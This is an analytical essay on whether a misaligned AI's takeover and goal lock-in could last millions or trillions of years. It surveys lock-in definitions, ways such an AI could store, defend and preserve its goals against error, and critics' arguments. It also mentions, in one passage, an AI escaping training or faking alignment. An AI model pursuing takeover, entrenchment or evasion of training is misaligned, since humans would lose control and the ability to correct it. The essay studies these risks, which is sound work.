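# Could a Misaligned AI's Lock-in Really Be Permanent? The Arguments That It Would Erode

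## What does it mean for a misaligned AI to lock in its goals?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. The goals need not be malicious. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour, and a system can learn a goal that fits the rewards but isn't the one its developers intended. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the worry is that a system able to outplan and outproduce everyone who might correct it could make the same sort of mistake.

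In this scenario, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One such system, or many copies acting together, gains military and economic power that nobody can contest. Almost any goal would give it a reason to keep that power, because most goals are easier to pursue with it. It then builds successors (later AI systems that carry on its work) and stops rivals from arising. By this point, humans may be dead, or alive but with no say in anything important. If the arrangement lasts, an error from a few years of engineering sets the course of everything afterwards. Writers on the subject call this last step lock-in, and it is the step sceptics dispute.

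Policy documents that discuss "loss of control" mostly leave its duration vague. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ on whether humans could ever regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* refers to cases with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues therefore plot scenarios on separate axes for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Their top category, strict loss of control, covers events that are both maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because its nature is so uncertain, which is reasonable for a policy paper. But disempowerment is the case where permanence is most open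 to argument, because regimes have often fallen, while extinction is irreversible.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Lock-in is central to the philosopher Toby Ord's account of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing that potential as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". These could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He counts a future as locked in when its key aspects are almost impossible to change. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

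The most detailed treatment of lock-in is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It says a feature of the future locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterward because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance. This definition includes human extinction, as well as a case with no ruler, in which independent groups send colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

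Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "probability" here to mean the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. A less informed person can therefore be unsure whether a lock-in has happened. They can think it 50% likely that a regime is very stable, which is different from thinking that the regime has a 50% chance of surviving.

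The philosopher William MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but still finds the word awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he focuses instead on effects that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, that last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change the expected value of the far future. Lock-in on the probabilistic definition is then a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold at which it begins.

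Suppose an AI controls every army and factory and wants to fill the Solar System with a particular kind of machine. Some humans survive, but they are powerless. The AI could hand power back tomorrow with one order, but it never will, because nothing it wants gives it a reason to. This future is almost impossible for the humans to change but easy for the AI to change, so whether it meets Ord's definition depends on whose options count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman drop that definition because it is often hard to say what options belong to an entity whose makers built it to dislike certain changes. The case is simple under their own definition. The observer would put the chance of a handover near zero, so humanity's exclusion is locked in. MacAskill agrees, and counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central cases the concept should capture.

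MacAskill differs from the other two on cases where the future stays open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the long-run future has a 50% chance of going well today, and that after an AI takes over the chance drops to 20% and stays there, with every outcome still possible. The range of possible outcomes has barely narrowed, so it is doubtful that anything has locked in. The takeover has still done lasting damage in expectation, so it counts as persistent path-dependence. MacAskill's own example is whether the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after superintelligence arrives. The resulting regime might change beyond recognition, but who won could still affect the value of the far future.

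Under the probabilistic definition, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very likely to stay within a much narrower range than before. This definition suits the argument over permanence because the sceptics and their opponents disagree about how probable a later change is. Its inventors admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. This matters less for a misaligned AI, since hardly anyone would mistake its goals for the result of human reflection.

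### What would have to persist

The phrase "some important feature" doesn't specify which feature, and this causes much of the confusion in the debate. At least three things might persist after a misaligned AI takes over, and they can end separately: the AI's exact goal, rule by that AI and its successors, and the exclusion of humans from control.

| What happens | The original goal | Rule by the AI and its successors | Exclusion of humans |
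|---|---|---|---|
| A successor emerges with a somewhat different goal and goes on ruling | ends | continues | continues |
| A rival AI, also misaligned, overthrows the first | ends | ends | continues |
| The machine civilisation collapses after humans have died out | ends | ends | continues |
| The AI finds that its goal is better served by sharing power with humans | continues | continues in part | ends |
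| Surviving humans retake control | ends | ends | ends |

Most sceptical arguments concern the first column. If an AI's goals change as it learns, or if small faults corrupt them, the original goal is lost, but the machines that hold the new goal may be just as unlikely to give humans a say. An argument from war between AI systems also applies to the second column. Very few of the arguments apply to the third, and those that do also need the premise that humans, or something they would recognise as an heir, still exist and can take advantage of the change.

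People sometimes also use "lock-in" to refer to the state of the world, which can change while all three of these stay fixed. The LessWrong essay *Until the stars burn out* gives a toy example of a paperclip maximiser, a standard hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At one stage it runs simulated minds that suffer, because they help with production. Later it works out that happy minds would be more efficient, and switches. This matters a great deal to anyone who cares about suffering, but the AI's goal and its grip on power stay the same. The essay classes this as one way a lock-in can end, which is fair if the suffering was what was locked in. The switch is not evidence, though, that misaligned rule is fragile.

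MacAskill argues that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term therefore has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. Preferring some civilisation to none is not enough, since there would be a civilisation either way. He suspects that most readers will make that judgement, but notes that people often say nobody can judge the quality of the far future.

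### Millions, billions and trillions of years

The debate uses three time scales, and "permanent" means something different on each.

The shortest timescale is millions of years on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about this one, since a civilisation could last that long without any growth or new technology. A regime willing to give those up would face few surprises, and they think it could avoid changes of values quite easily.

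The next timescale is how long Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years, though MacAskill more cautiously says hundreds of millions. Anything that lasts longer has to leave the planet, which requires much more advanced technology than humanity has now.

Life in space might continue for trillions of years beyond that. Predictions over such periods deserve less confidence, because a trillion years is more than seventy times the present age of the universe and people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are indeed less confident here. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, but they would more firmly defend a probability of at least 20% that such a society is feasible.

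On these timescales, refuting lock-in is much harder than refuting permanence, and a sceptic can do the second without doing the first. A lock-in that ended after a billion years would fill only a thousandth of a trillion-year future, so it would not be permanent. But it would have lasted some 200,000 times as long as the history of writing, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still call it a lock-in of values. They require only that a lock-in last for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good humanity's long-run future is.

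### Feasible is not the same as likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say explicitly that *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what is technologically feasible. They claim that with AGI, a group holding most of the world's economic and military power could set up an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years. They call an institution with uncontested economic and military power a dominant institution. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would build one.

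The argument needs some work before it applies to a misaligned AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine founders who have solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals one means it to have, and who use the solution to build loyal machines. A misaligned AI exists because somebody failed to solve that problem. They reply that if the problem stays unsolved while AI systems become more numerous and more capable, misaligned AIs will probably end up ruling the world. That seems right, but it only explains how such an AI might come to power. It leaves open whether the AI could make successors that share its goals, which is another alignment problem.

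One argument gives some reason to think lock-in is likely as well as feasible. If a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, then over a long enough period it will almost certainly end up in one. This assumes that stable states are easier to enter than to leave, which the sceptics dispute. Even believers in lock-in expect its effect to be limited. MacAskill thinks that events this century will remove only about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and that most of this reduction will come from sources other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

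### The case against permanence

Some of the doubt comes from people who take lock-in seriously. Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that AI may make this century the most important in history, then listed lock-in among the argument's weak points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. (*AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, later provided some of the missing analysis.) Karnofsky did not think this weakness defeated his larger case, since even without lock-in, this century could be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them.

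The economist Robin Hanson is the most persistent critic, and several of the arguments against permanence appear in Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. The main ones in circulation are these:

- Copying and hardware errors might slowly corrupt a stored goal, a worry that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise themselves in order to answer it.
- Goals may drift with experience: Hanson observes that people, firms and nations all change their values, and he doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate compartment safe from everything else it learns.
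- Competition may replace the original goal with whatever wins, and Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, warns that such pressures could produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen.
- Large, old systems decay, as Hanson says of software, which needs no biological body to keep it alive and rots anyway.
- The goal may give no clear answer in situations that nobody foresaw, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that a very cautious regime might have to halt philosophy, or even technology, to keep out of them.
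- Distance may pull a spreading civilisation apart, as *Until the stars burn out* suggests, and Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth to face expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.
- Any small yearly chance of ending, the hazard rate, adds up over cosmic time, which is the central point of *Until the stars burn out*.

Competition could displace a misaligned AI's goal without making the future any more open. Karnofsky regards it as the source of change that new technology is least likely to remove, so it may be the sceptics' best argument. But he also points out that its long-run results could be quite predictable, with the galaxy full of whichever beings work hardest and grab the most. Hanson likewise treats selection among rivals as a second route to fixed values, alongside conquest by a single power. If it is uncertain today whether unrestrained competition will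 prevail, its victory would sharply narrow the range of possible futures and would itself count as a lock-in on the probabilistic definition.

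## Why think such a lock-in could last for millions or trillions of years?

All past rulers shared a weakness. They had to work through other people, who wanted other things and eventually died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AGI would remove this weakness and make a durable lock-in possible. They argue that a goal can be preserved as information without losing any detail, that AI systems can pursue it faithfully, and that an institution run by such systems can fend off anything that might dislodge it, provided it begins with uncontested power.

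### Storing, serving and defending a goal

Writing preserves a founder's wishes badly. We can't know what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. With AGI, founders could instead preserve a whole mind, which later officials could ask new questions. It might be a detailed simulation of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed awkward cases with the founders at length. Because the mind would be digital, error correction (storing information redundantly so that machines can detect and undo random faults) would protect it from small errors. Copies on several continents would protect it from fires and earthquakes. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy every copy.

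A stored goal achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Human staff also care about status, sex and staying alive, whereas AI staff could in principle care only about the institution's goal. The institution could test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems this reliable, but they think the founders of a lock-in would face an easier version of the usual alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the founders wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than themselves. Once they had banned rival systems, they could use slow and expensive methods. They could also accept AI systems that only roughly shared their values, since one imperfect handover may lose less of those values than an imperfect handover in every generation. To limit later drift, the institution could use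 resets, majority votes and supervision, and the three think it more likely than not that these could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift.

The third part is defence. If loyal machines do every essential job, opponents can't hurt the institution by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and it could watch them. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watcher with that much computing power for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so one more decade at those rates would cut the cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year. AGI might also make the world much richer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that so much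 watching would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing rival power or escaping into space.

Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster destroys humanity, or ends civilisation for good, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant and applied equally to machines, they would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The argument for such a long lock-in therefore depends on machines being hardier than people, which they probably would be. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. Machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored fuel could keep running without sunlight or plants.

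The three authors say that storage and defence "seem solid" but call loyalty "somewhat less certain", because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Setting aliens aside, they judge that a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible. The argument needs all three parts, so they can be no more confident in that judgement than they are in loyalty.

### What ended past regimes

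Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons why past regimes ended, and argue that these reasons might stop applying. This is their reply to the historical record, which looks like strong evidence against a lock-in lasting millions of years or more.

Foreign intervention is one reason past regimes have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. He argues on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states depend on committed successors, but have to expose them to demoralising outside influences to keep up with freer rivals. A world government would have no such rivals, which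 is why Caplan sees movement towards one as the great political danger.

New technology has also changed what people value. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when essentially all important technologies have been invented. It might end sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

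The importance of ageing and death is more disputed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and has put an 80% chance on Stalin still ruling Russia today if Stalin had found a way not to age. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed in an interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had used data on political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age affect a ruler's chance of losing power at any given time. When he removed the effect of ageing, dictators' average time in power rose by only about four years, from around 12. He attributed this to the dangerous people around dictators, who usually remove them before they can die of old age.

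In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik gives figures that support part of this explanation. He examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign powers 16. But his count leaves out natural deaths and orderly successions, so it cannot show how often dictators die in office.

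In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that among authoritarian leaders since the Cold War who had held power for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31%, while coups accounted for 10%. Ageing therefore matters most for rulers who have already dealt with other threats to their rule, and Sandberg's average hides this. An average gain of four years could mean that 98 dictators in 100 gain nothing and the other two gain two centuries each. A commenter on the essay *Against immortality* doubted that existing data would be rich enough to show whether 2% of dictators could find a way to hold on for a thousand years or more.

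A dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes an earlier study in which Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. But a regime can survive a change of leader and still change course, as the Soviet Union did when Khrushchev loosened Stalin's repression. So Caplan could be right about how succession affects ideology even if Sandberg is right about how long the average dictator lasts.

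The last of the four causes is internal rebellion. Svolik's figures suggest that an unageing dictator would still have to worry about generals and ministers, so immortality alone would do little to keep the average ruler in power. If AI systems that shared the ruler's goal replaced the army and the civil service, nobody would be in a position to stage a coup, and with a large enough advantage in force the regime could defeat any popular revolt. Most of the expected stability therefore depends on loyal subordinates, which is the part of the argument its authors trust least.

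They also suspect that a lock-in might not take much deliberate effort. Values might settle by themselves if the world reached technological maturity, people stopped dying, anyone could easily align AI with any goal, and no goal made its holders better at gaining power.

### What MacAskill adds

MacAskill accepts this argument, and in *Persistent Path-Dependence* he adds other ways early events could shape the far future. He grants that history has changed constantly but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

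Some of his mechanisms give people more control over what comes after them. Death has always limited how long any set of values can stay dominant, but digital minds needn't die. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and putting a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. That might deal with disloyal insiders, but the copies might plot against each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of a person can come into conflict.

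Designing new beings could avoid that problem. A regime that chose its citizens' preferences would have little need to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of it. Moral views could also become fixed without a dictator, if each generation designed the next one to agree with it. People might also alter their own minds. A zealot could choose to become permanently certain of a religion, whatever the evidence.

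Other mechanisms reduce the chance of disruption. Technological maturity would end surprising inventions, and advanced AI would make better forecasts, so rulers would be less likely to lose power through a blunder. MacAskill also discusses defence-dominance, in which territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, but he thinks star systems might be defensible indefinitely. If so, whoever settled them first could keep them. A lock-in would then not need a single ruler, since several powers could hold their shares forever. The race to claim star systems could come early, because he estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

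Rulers wouldn't need all of this on the first day. A few secure years could give them time to arrange many more, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, begins within ten years.

His estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century is consistent with a one-in-three chance of lock-in, but also with no lock-in at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future will be worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances. The variance is then 0.25, and a fall of a third leaves about 0.167. A one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome for good, with nothing changing otherwise, would produce that fall on average. But the variance would fall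 by about the same amount if this century settled nothing but was certain to move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. The estimate also covers far more than misaligned AI, so it is weak evidence about how long such an AI would rule.

### Does the argument need human founders?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider human founders and aligned AI, and expressly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. In the earlier *Value lock-in notes*, which comes closer to that case, Riedel (2021) argued that if stable, goal-directed AGI exists, such an agent could feasibly fix its own goals permanently. This argument does not depend on human founders, but it assumes that the agent is stable, which is much of what the sceptics dispute.

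It helps to separate the premises and ask how each kind of ruler would meet them.

| Premise | Institution with human founders | Misaligned AI after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can copy the goal | Founders must transfer their values into a digital mind | The AI is already a digital mind |
| Backups survive local accidents | Founders spread them around the world | The AI can do the same |
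| The ruler tries to keep power | Founders must make this part of the institution's purpose | Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to |
| Nobody can contest its power | Founders must persuade or defeat everyone else | The takeover scenario assumes this |
| Its workers share the goal | Founders must solve the alignment problem | Copies may share it, but new designs may not |
| The goal survives learning | Founders must guard against drift | The AI must guard against it too |

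An AI can store its goals more easily than human founders can store theirs, because the founders have to work out what they value and explain it to a machine. An AI can save a copy of itself, which preserves its goal even if no one, including the AI, could put that goal into words. It could later consult the copy about hard cases. MacAskill suggests that officials could do something similar for a human constitution by reloading the original AI to check that its successors still follow the founders' intentions.

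The defence premise also carries over, at least when a single AI takes control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a human regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. An AI that had completed a takeover would already have done most of this. It might not even need to watch a population. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard killing everyone and replacing them with loyal machines as "wildly beyond the requirements for stability", but a misaligned AI might do it anyway to get the land and energy people use. The premise fails if many AI systems with different goals take over together, because none would be dominant. Such a world would need something like MacAskill's defence-dominance to stay as it was.

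Whether the AI's workers would share its goal depends partly on what the goal is. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, an exact copy wants the same thing, and the two can cooperate without any theory of alignment. If it wants its own reward counter to read as high as possible, each copy cares about a different counter, so the copies are potential rivals, like the Politburo of Stalins. They might still agree to keep humans out of power, but one AI's goal would no longer direct the whole system.

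Exact copies might also not be enough, because an AI that wants to become more capable may have to build a new kind of system, and it would then face its own alignment problem. But it would have some of the same advantages as human founders. Human-level ability is enough for the lock-in argument, so a cautious AI could stay in power without superintelligent successors. It could stop upgrading and ban anything more capable. After it had won, it could also spend centuries studying a new design before using it.

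An AI that is still competing with human developers or other AI systems doesn't have that time, though, and may have to build stronger successors quickly or lose. Its own makers failed to give it the goals they intended under much the same conditions. It also might not accept a successor that only roughly shares its goals. Human founders might accept an AI that mostly shared their values as an improvement on leaving the future to their descendants, but an AI that can preserve itself exactly has less reason to compromise.

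One reason the authors give for expecting stable goals is also weaker here. They argue that if an AI explicitly aims at something very close to what its training rewards, it is hard to see why more training would change that aim. This helps founders who understand how training shapes goals. A misaligned AI may have learned a different goal, like the agent that ran to the coin's old position instead of to the coin. More training with the coin in new places would probably have changed what that agent pursued. Such an AI has a reason to escape further training, or to behave during training as though it already had the intended goal. Once in power, it could choose its own training, but it would have to understand its goal well enough not to train it away.

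So the argument applies best to an AI that takes control quickly, in roughly its final form, with a goal that its copies can share. It is weaker for an AI that needs several generations of hastily built successors, because the system that ends up in control may have a different goal from the first. That system would then have the time and the motive to preserve its own goal, and surviving humans would have no more say in it than in the original.

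## Would copying and hardware errors slowly corrupt the goal?

Even an AI that builds no successors and never changes its design has to run on hardware that is prone to errors. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, disks wear out, and chips occasionally miscalculate. Each fault is tiny, but an enormous number would occur over a billion years, and whenever the AI copied itself, it might copy the damage too. The goal would then decay like a text that scribes recopy for centuries.

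Spare copies seem only to delay this. If each copy has some chance of going wrong, sooner or later enough of them will go wrong together. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács 1986) gives a rigorous version of the point. A fixed number of unreliable memory cells can hold even one bit for only a limited time, though that limit grows exponentially with the number of cells. So the objection is right that a fixed number of copies cannot preserve a goal forever. But because the growth is exponential, a few extra copies can make the goal last much longer. What matters for lock-in is how many copies it takes to last a billion years, or a trillion.

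### Voting among copies

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and take the majority value. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time, the majority of five 0.9%, and the majority of seven 0.3%. Each extra pair of copies divides the error by roughly three, so the error falls exponentially with the number of copies. When faults are rarer, each extra pair reduces the error by a much larger factor.

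A single vote at the end would be useless, though. Over a long enough period, every copy will have flipped several times, so the majority value would be random. The machine has to compare the copies often and overwrite any that disagree with the majority before faults build up.

Computation is harder to protect than storage, because each step uses the results of earlier steps and a mistake can spread. The mathematician John von Neumann studied machines whose voting components could also fail in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He found that, in the most favourable arrangement, repeated voting holds the error rate at a stable level if each component fails less than one time in six. For components that fail 8% of the time, that level is about 10%. Above the one-in-six threshold, the output degenerates until it is no better than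 a coin toss.

A stable 10% error rate is too high to be useful, and a machine with a single output line cannot be more reliable than the last component on that line. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of many lines. A bundle meant "yes" if at least 93% of its lines were active and "no" if at most 7% were. After each step, extra components corrected any drift by moving the bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. With components that failed one time in 200, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctioned about 3% of the time, a bundle of 10,000 lines about three times in ten billion, and a bundle of 20,000 lines about once in 10¹⁸ operations.

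The failure rate falls exponentially as the bundle grows, so the necessary size grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. One of von Neumann's examples was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors, which required bundles of about 14,000 lines. Running the same computer for a billion years would mean about a trillion times as many operations, but by his figures it would need only about twice as much hardware, with bundles of about 28,000 lines. Modern components also fail far less often than one time in 200, so they need much less redundancy.

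Von Neumann had to assume that the intricate wiring between his components never failed. Gács removed that assumption by designing a simple row of cells in which the error correction exists only as software and repairs itself, so the machinery that corrects errors can also be unreliable. His proof covers temporary faults, after which a cell works normally again, so something still has to replace cells that fail permanently.

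### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in *AGI and Lock-in* that errors would be extremely unlikely over millions or even billions of years. When a reader asked how much bigger a petabyte of data would have to be to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%, Finnveden replied with a calculation.

Finnveden took a published failure rate for ordinary computer memory, which gives each bit a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day. Over a billion years, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, an unprotected bit would flip about 5.5 times on average. Its chance of never flipping is e⁻⁵·⁵, or 0.4%, so an unprotected petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would turn into noise.

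If each bit is stored three times and all three copies are reset to the majority value once a day, the majority goes wrong only if two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per bit over a billion years. At that rate, one or two million bits in a petabyte would still end up wrong. With five copies, three must flip on the same day. There are ten possible sets of three, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without one wrong bit.

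The same formula covers seven copies and a trillion years:

| Copies of each bit | Chance of any error in a petabyte over a billion years | Over a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain | certain |
| 3 | practically certain | practically certain |
| 5 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| 7 | about 1 in 200 trillion | about 1 in 200 billion |

Adding two copies therefore more than offsets a period a thousand times as long. How often the AI resets the copies also matters. If it reset its five copies once a year instead of once a day, about 13 bits would be wrong after a billion years.

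Voting within one building doesn't protect against an earthquake or fire, so Finnveden added full backups at five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its backup (about once every three years) and the AI replaces lost backups within a day, the data is destroyed only if all five sites fail on the same day. The chance that this never happens in a billion years is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

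Cleverer methods than plain copying could protect the data with much less storage. Jason Resch (2018), in *physics question*, a post to a futurist mailing list, describes spreading data over 200 drives so that any 100 of them can reconstruct it. This takes only twice the storage of a single copy. If drives last 25 years on average and a replacement takes three days to fill, the data is lost only when more than 100 drives fail within a few days of each other. Resch estimated that this would take around 10²⁰⁰ years on average. That isn't a realistic forecast, since something else would destroy the drives long before then, but it shows that independent random failures wouldn't limit how long the data lasts.

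### Could an AI afford it?

The reader then objected that if 24 of every 25 units of storage are redundant, a civilisation uses 96% of its capacity to guard against errors, and a less careful rival could use that capacity to outgrow it. Finnveden agreed that this would be a big handicap if it applied to every bit the civilisation handled. But only a few crucial files need so much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If those files made up a millionth of everything in storage, 25-fold redundancy would increase the total by 0.0024%. Finnveden also suggested that errors might harm careless rivals much as cancer harms an animal, by splitting them into factions that a united enemy could defeat.

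An AI without rivals might still accept some risk of drift in order to have, say, ten times as much usable storage in the meantime. For most goals, that looks like a bad trade. An AI with modest aims would have enough resources to protect its goal anyway, and an AI that wanted as much as possible would care most about the vast resources of space, which it could use only later. The exceptions are an AI that cares much more about the near future than the distant future, or one that doesn't much mind the most likely kinds of drift. Such an AI might not protect its goal for a billion years, but only because it had little interest in doing so.

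### What the calculation assumes

Error correction works only if the data is digital. A bit has two permitted values, so hardware can reset a slightly weak signal to the nearer one. Small deviations in an analogue quantity add up because there are no permitted values to reset it to. It looks safe to assume that an AI's data would be digital. Forethought notes that almost all of today's AI systems run on discrete numbers, and that digital machines can imitate analogue ones to any desired precision.

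Finnveden's calculation also assumes a functioning civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware, because error correction can't save a disk that has lost its magnetism. An AI that ruled an industrial economy would have such a civilisation. The copying has to be reliable too, and David Rosenthal points out in *Bit Preservation* (2010) that moving data to new machines every few years introduces errors of its own. He also cites a claim that operator error caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. A civilisation of machines might make fewer such mistakes, but its maintenance software could still have bugs.

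Finnveden's assumed fault rate may be too low. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber's *DRAM Errors in the Wild* analysed two and a half years of memory errors in Google's servers and found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours of operation for each megabit of memory, about 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate. At those rates, five copies would leave between 6 and 140 wrong bits in the petabyte after a billion years. Seven copies would bring the chance of any error back below one in a million.

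They also found that the errors weren't spread evenly, a problem that is harder to fix with extra copies. Among the memory modules that had any errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94% of the errors, mostly because of physical defects that caused errors repeatedly. If all five copies of a bit sit in one defective module, their faults aren't independent, and the calculation that multiplies three small probabilities together is wrong. The AI would have to keep the copies on separate hardware.

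Real storage systems also do worse than such models predict. Rosenthal's *Keeping Bits Safe* describes a six-month test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which about one byte in a billion went permanently bad, even though most of the storage systems had built-in redundancy. That is about a twentieth of the rate Finnveden assumed for unprotected memory, whereas in his model keeping just three copies cuts the rate more than ten-billionfold. Rosenthal also argues that no affordable experiment could prove a system reliable enough to give a petabyte even a 50% chance of lasting a century. If a thousand such systems were just reliable enough, a year of testing might show about five flipped bits, too few to support a firm conclusion. A ruling AI could spend far more on protecting one file than archivists with tight budgets and ever more data can, but it would have no way to test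 a billion-year guarantee either.

### One fault in every copy

Voting doesn't help when every copy has the same fault. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the software tried to convert a number that was too large, and that the engineers had designed each unit to shut down after any such error. Both units shut down almost simultaneously, although neither was physically damaged. The engineers had planned for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

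Suppose a fault that can change the same bit in every copy of the AI's goal occurs once every ten million years on average (an invented figure). About a hundred such faults would occur in a billion years, however many copies the AI kept. Finnveden's 99.99% is therefore only the chance that the goal survives random, independent bit flips. The goal's true chance of survival depends mostly on shared faults, and nobody knows how common those would be over a billion years.

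The AI could do a lot about them. It could run its copies on machines of different designs with separately written software, which *Keeping Bits Safe* recommends but describes as expensive for human archives. It could also keep some copies that no program can overwrite. Forethought points out that events that damage many bits at once tend to be noticeable, because someone sees the accident or the system stops working. Ariane's fault was obvious in this way. To replace a goal unnoticed, a fault would have to alter every copy in the same way and leave a working AI with a different goal. That seems much less likely than a fault that just stops the AI from working.

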